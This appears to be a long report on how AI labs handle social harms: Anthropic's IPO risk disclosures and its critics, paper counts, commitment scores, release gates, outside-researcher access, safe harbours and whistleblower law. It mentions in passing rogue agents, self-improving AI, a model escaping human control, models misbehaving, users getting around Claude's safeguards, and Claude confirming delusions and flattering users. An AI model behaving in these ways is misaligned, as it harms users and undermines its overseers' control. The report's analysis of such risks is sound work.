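Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic told investors, but no one else, what could go wrong for them. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) notes that the risk discussion makes up about 30% of the prospectus. It covers job losses and rogue agents, but as possible costs to Anthropic. A worker's job loss matters in such a document if she might sue, or if voters might demand a tax on AI.

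He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. In it, the company would have to explain who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, the records and the authority to overrule it. He would base the statement on the company's legal duty to report on the people it affects. He argues that Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts rather than their results.

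Chakravorti's best example is the loss of skills. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling. Yet in a 2025 survey by the Societal Impacts team, Anthropic's engineers said they feared losing the skills they needed to catch Claude's mistakes. Anthropic had published the survey, so it wasn't hiding the problem. Its lawyers may have judged that the problem wouldn't cost shareholders much, which is Chakravorti's point.

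Some of his other examples are weaker. With Oxfam he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands and a Kenyan worker's traumatic job labelling toxic text. Neither case involved Claude. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to answer for every algorithm, but it could report harms its own researchers have measured, such as how often Claude confirms a user's delusions.

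A Public Risk Statement would have the same weakness as the Public Benefit Report if Anthropic wrote it without an outside check. Companies have their accounts audited because investors don't trust them to check their own figures. Chakravorti argues that investors, as well as the public, need the risk statement, since harm to the public can later reach them as lawsuits or lost customers. That argument may make the statement more likely to be written, but it would again favour the harms that cost Anthropic money.

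### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The short statement ends by charging that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the three complaints behind it: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, it gave up its promise to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

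The complaint about self-improving AI is the best supported, because Anthropic both warned about the technology and made the business case for it in its prospectus. The company did weaken its promise, but the word "quietly" in the statement is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan explained the change to a national magazine. Its lobbying record is mixed, since it supported California's frontier AI law before circulating its draft federal bill.

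More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the group that organised it. Anyone can sign through a form on the website, so the names are more informative than the total. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, and Gretchen Krueger, the former OpenAI researcher who said some of ChatGPT's harm had been foreseen. Nate Soares, who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

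Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories agree on very little, but all see a threat in a company that has come to believe the world is better off with it in charge. The breadth of the coalition is decent evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but it offers little guidance on what the company should do instead, because Verdon and Soares would give opposite answers. A few signatories, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, compete with Anthropic or have built rival labs.

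The statement singles out Anthropic on the grounds that only Anthropic markets itself on a reputation for safety. This is a fair complaint about advertising, but other companies could draw the wrong lesson from it. A lab that never warned anyone about its products could not be accused of hypocrisy, and might conclude that it was safer to employ no one who studied their harms.

Despite the criticism, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest listing ever. It closed its first day worth about $1.76 trillion, but its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Daniela Amodei praised the company's "safety-first" culture at the Nasdaq in New York while Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

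An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a general defence based on the race to the top, without addressing the three complaints individually. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried "to show that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to its vision. Anthropic judges itself against its rivals, whereas its critics ask whether it is safe enough. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation needs.

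### The cost of refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is the strongest evidence that the company will give up business for a principle. The government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

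Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely took its side, as Nolan reported, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra guarantees.

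The stand may also have brought Anthropic some customers and recruits, so its net cost is unclear. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. But nobody could have been sure of this growth in February, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted the terms, because the work was lawful.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is more relevant to in-house research on social harms than most of its sacrifices, because mass surveillance is a social risk. The company kept its restrictions on a customer's use of Claude in the same month that it dropped a limit on what it could build itself. It lost one very large customer by refusing, but limiting how long lonely people talk to Claude, or how many staff a firm may replace with it, would restrict what Anthropic sells to everybody else.

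## What labs publish, and who can check it

Leaks, lawsuits and resignations mostly show companies at their worst moments, so they are a poor guide to what the industry normally studies. Two research groups have tried to measure that more systematically, one by counting papers and the other by scoring companies' promises.

### A count of 9,439 papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five companies and six American universities published about generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

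The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", and added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. That gave them 9,439 papers. They kept those that used words such as "safety", "bias" or "governance", then had an OpenAI model check which were about safety or reliability. This left 1,178, which a model sorted into eight categories by title and abstract.

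The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and testing, which labs mostly do before releasing a model. Even among the papers on testing, the researchers estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with products in use. Their best-known figure, 4%, is the share of all the companies' generative AI papers whose titles or abstracts contained words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". The share for universities was 6%.

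Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Their counts give these rates for four of the eight subjects:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
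| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addictive design | 4 | 4 |

The word lists cover social risk poorly. They have no terms for loneliness or emotional dependence, and their only terms for employment are "hiring" and "recruiting". The 2023 study of jobs by OpenAI's economists would count only if its abstract used a listed word. The researchers found no paper on addiction or attachment to AI, but their sample ended in the month OpenAI and MIT published their studies of emotional reliance.

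### Why the companies publish so little on products in use

Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A lab that publishes evidence of harm may lose customers, attract regulation or help someone sue it. They call the companies' secrecy about usage records "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

The table partly supports this explanation. Companies published at twice the universities' rate on accuracy, which customers will pay for. They published at about a third of the universities' rate on misinformation, which few customers will pay to reduce in the world. But both groups published at about the same low rate on behaviour, the subject closest to emotional dependence. The table counts only six company papers on behaviour, so a few more or fewer would change that comparison.

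Universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives can't directly explain why their figure is only 6%. Academics may lack the data, which would make the companies' secrecy an indirect cause. They may also follow the labs' lead, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The figure is also low partly because the sample starts almost three years before ChatGPT, when there were few widely used products to study.

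Some of the missing work may exist but wasn't counted. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with new models. OpenAI reports its tests for emotional reliance in its system cards. They also didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Other studies may never have been published. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the researchers suspect that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons.

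Small teams are another likely cause. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine people at the end of 2025. But companies decide how many people to hire, so commercial motives may also explain why the teams are small. The researchers also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that the greatest danger is a model that escapes human control. That belief could lead a lab to focus on alignment even if it had nothing to sell. Since alignment also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, labs have both ideological and commercial reasons to work on it, and counting papers can't show how much each reason contributes.

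The count is also getting old. By November 2026, Anthropic listed 221 posts by its research and engineering teams. Societal Impacts and Economics together had 51, the same number as Alignment. Posts are not equivalent to papers, and many of these are about how people use Claude rather than about harm, but 23% is a much larger share than readers would expect from the 4% figure.

### Scores for promises to the White House

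In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. One was to report on what their models can and can't do, including risks to society. Another was to prioritise research on those risks. The administration set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two team members independently scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

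Seven companies earned the point for reporting on societal risks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI. Meta and Microsoft did not. The White House had given fairness and bias as its examples of societal risks, and companies could earn the point with fairly narrow tests. Anthropic earned it by reporting tests for discrimination, stereotypes and help with weapons.

On research into societal risks, Google scored 100%, OpenAI and Meta 75%, and Anthropic 50%, against an average of 55%. Wang and colleagues followed the wording of the commitment, asking whether a company had empowered its trust and safety staff, advanced AI safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. The scores therefore provide very little information about research on jobs, dependence or public life, and a lab could score 100% without having studied whether its chatbot made people lonely.

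A score based on public documents can also be too low or too high. Anthropic got no point for privacy, though it had published the Clio paper shortly before the cut-off. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps.

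No score of this kind can detect a study that a company stopped. Meta had shelved Project Mercury four years before the cut-off, and none of the 30 questions would have revealed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them and require companies to report on their progress. That would make the scores more reliable, but they would still depend on evidence that the companies write themselves.

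### Which social risks can stop a release

For more than a year, OpenAI's rules for releasing models covered one social risk, persuasion. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" in any category after it had added safeguards.

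The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches a "high" level in one of these, the framework bars OpenAI from releasing it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

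OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what would replace the gate: the company's written rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

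This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign needs fake accounts and an audience as well as a persuasive model, so a laboratory test can't show how much damage it would do. But attackers also need more than a model to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI still lets that risk hold up a release. A test could at least show the company that a new model was much more persuasive than the last. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its new list of subjects for further research. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the framework's first version.

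Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The five conditions that a risk must now meet before OpenAI tracks it may have a more lasting effect. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Job loss could meet the severity condition. If five million people each lost $60,000 in wages (invented numbers), the loss would total $300 billion. But it would build up over years, and governments could remedy some of it, so it would probably fail the last condition. Emotional dependence is also gradual, and loneliness is not new. Most social risks are slow, so a framework with these conditions will leave them out however many people they affect.

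OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The term covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. The framework describes levels of danger that a model might reach for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to watch for misuse after release.

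Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. This is probably the closest any of the three labs has come to a current release gate for a social risk. The threshold covers people who misuse a model to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and would not apply to someone who grows too attached to Gemini. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and its periodic risk reports can't block a release.

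OpenAI's recent work on its safety rules has focused on risks other than social harms. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so OpenAI will commit substantial resources to a risk it tracks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, covers technical safeguards, operating practices and incidents in which models misbehave. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers containing models, testing their alignment and preventing misuse.

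None of the three labs has set a level of job loss, loneliness or dependence that would stop a release, though OpenAI tests new models for emotional reliance.

Even the existing gates leave a lot to the companies' discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the promises included qualifiers such as "as appropriate", and most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. This is a particular problem for social risks, because few people would have listed flattery as a danger before April 2025.

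California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a lab can't be fined for breaking a rule on dependence if its framework doesn't contain one.

A release gate would make a company act on a finding. Most other proposals address earlier stages, when a company chooses the questions, controls the data or decides what to publish.

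### Data for outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, which used Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Like Anthropic's staff, the researchers saw only summaries.

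A Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude and found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

An Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The results don't show which caused which, since a cheerful user may also draw a warmer reply. METR, an evaluation group, is estimating how much time programmers save with Claude Code, and its early results suggest that newer models save more.

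Anthropic chose all three groups. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the groups had expertise the company lacked, and that the company already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt. That is a sensible way to run a pilot, but a group that hopes to be invited back may hesitate to propose the question most awkward for the company.

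The contracts were fairly good. They let Anthropic review the work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that might help people break its rules. They also explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. OpenAI's review of outside economists' work is broader because it also covers "appropriate context".

Anthropic still made the final decision on what data the groups received. Its staff read every description before sharing it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions, giving a brief reason each time, to keep out details of how people had got around Claude's safeguards. They also dropped all of Oxford's answers to one question because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude. The company has published the data that the groups received, so other researchers can check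 the conclusions against it, but they can't check whether Claude described the conversations correctly.

That matters because Claude will report a problem in almost any conversation if a question requires it to name one. Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The outside partners had little chance to correct for this. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the partners practised on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations from real Claude users.

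The pilot loosened Anthropic's control over questions, data and publication but didn't require the company to change Claude in response. Its main weakness is the gaps in its data. The sample had no conversations from business plans or from firms that connect their own software to Claude, so researchers can't learn much from it about employers replacing staff. Each study also drew a new random sample, which protected privacy but prevented researchers from following the same people over time. For example, they could count lonely conversations in May but couldn't find out whether the people in them were lonelier by August.

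Privacy seems a smaller obstacle than the company might have feared. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software. The programme had been slow and laborious to run. As of August 2026, Anthropic was inviting researchers to register their interest but had not decided whether it could expand the programme.

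Strauss and colleagues would make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Under their proposal, approved academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They compare this to the rules for reporting financial trades. They would also protect companies from some legal liability for what the records reveal, since fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for harm. But the same protection could make it harder for an injured user to win compensation.

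### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside researchers can also test a chatbot without any company data. Suppose a psychologist opens 50 accounts and poses as a depressed teenager in each, to see how often the chatbot encourages her to talk to her parents. Using false identities may break the company's terms, and the company could close her accounts or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that people who test in good faith won't face these consequences.

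This protection helps with choosing questions and publishing results, because the company neither picks the study nor approves the paper. It also partly solves the lack of data, since the psychologist produces her own.

The companies promised the White House that they would reward people who report weaknesses in their systems. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI full marks on this promise, but gave eight of the 16 companies zero. They also cite earlier research that found companies' legal protections for outside testers unclear and uneven, which may deter people from reporting problems.

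Companies mostly reward people who find security flaws or ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's programme was invitation-only in 2024, and its newest part covered methods that defeat the safeguards across many subjects. A chatbot that gently discourages a teenager from seeing friends may be working as designed, so a security team might not regard it as a flaw. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts. As of late 2026, no general American law appears to protect people who test AI for social harm, so they depend mainly on each company's terms.

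Offering a safe harbour would be a small burden, and a company confident in its product should have little reason to refuse. But testers see only how the chatbot answers them. The psychologist can show that it gives bad advice to an invented teenager, but she can't show how many real teenagers receive such advice or what happens to them afterwards. Companies would also need a way to distinguish her from someone who claims to be doing research but is looking for ways to misuse the model.

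### Protection for whistleblowers

Frances Haugen had to break Facebook's rules to reveal what its researchers knew about teenagers. Whistleblower laws stop employers from punishing staff for certain disclosures, so they mainly weaken a company's control over what gets published.

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

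The protection was not written for people who study social risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a researcher found that a new model had made 200,000 people a little more isolated, there would be no single incident to report. She also might not count as a covered employee, because measuring loneliness is not obviously part of managing safety incidents.

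OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its Preparedness Framework, but the framework no longer covers persuasion and never covered dependence or jobs.

Older laws may help her more. California also protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected breach of any law, so she could report that her employer had deceived consumers about a harm it had measured. But a company that quietly shelves an honest study may not have broken any law. These laws also protect reports to officials much better than they protect conversations with journalists, and officials may do nothing. Her position would be stronger if the company published something like Bhaskar Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement, because she could point to a specific claim that her evidence contradicts.

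### Money at arm's length

Arm's-length funding means someone other than the company decides who gets the money. This gives the company less control over which questions are studied and lets researchers publish without worrying about their next grant.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is itself an example. Three charitable foundations supported it, and Strauss and colleagues work for a project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. Any of the five companies would be very unlikely to pay for a paper with that conclusion. But foundations have opinions too, and one that favours strict regulation may prefer researchers who expect to find harm.

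Companies can also fund research without choosing the projects. American carmakers and the federal government set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study exhaust fumes. Each side supplied half of the institute's core funding, and independent scientists picked the projects. AI has no established equivalent in late 2026. OpenAI selects the projects for its Economic Research Exchange, and Anthropic chose the partners for its pilot and paid for their use of Anthropic Insights. The $200 million that Anthropic pledged in June for research on AI and the economy could become arm's-length funding if the company let an independent body distribute it.

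The weakness of this remedy is that funding doesn't give researchers access. At the rate Anthropic's researchers estimated for Clio, analyzing a sample as large as Stanford's would cost about $120, though a study with many questions would cost more. A university can afford that without a foundation's help, but it needs Anthropic's agreement to run the study.

Independent funding would help more with research that doesn't need company records. Following 5,000 chatbot users and non-users for two years, at a hypothetical $200 per person per year, would cost $2 million before salaries. No lab would have to approve such a study, and the researchers could continue it after a company replaced the model their subjects started with.
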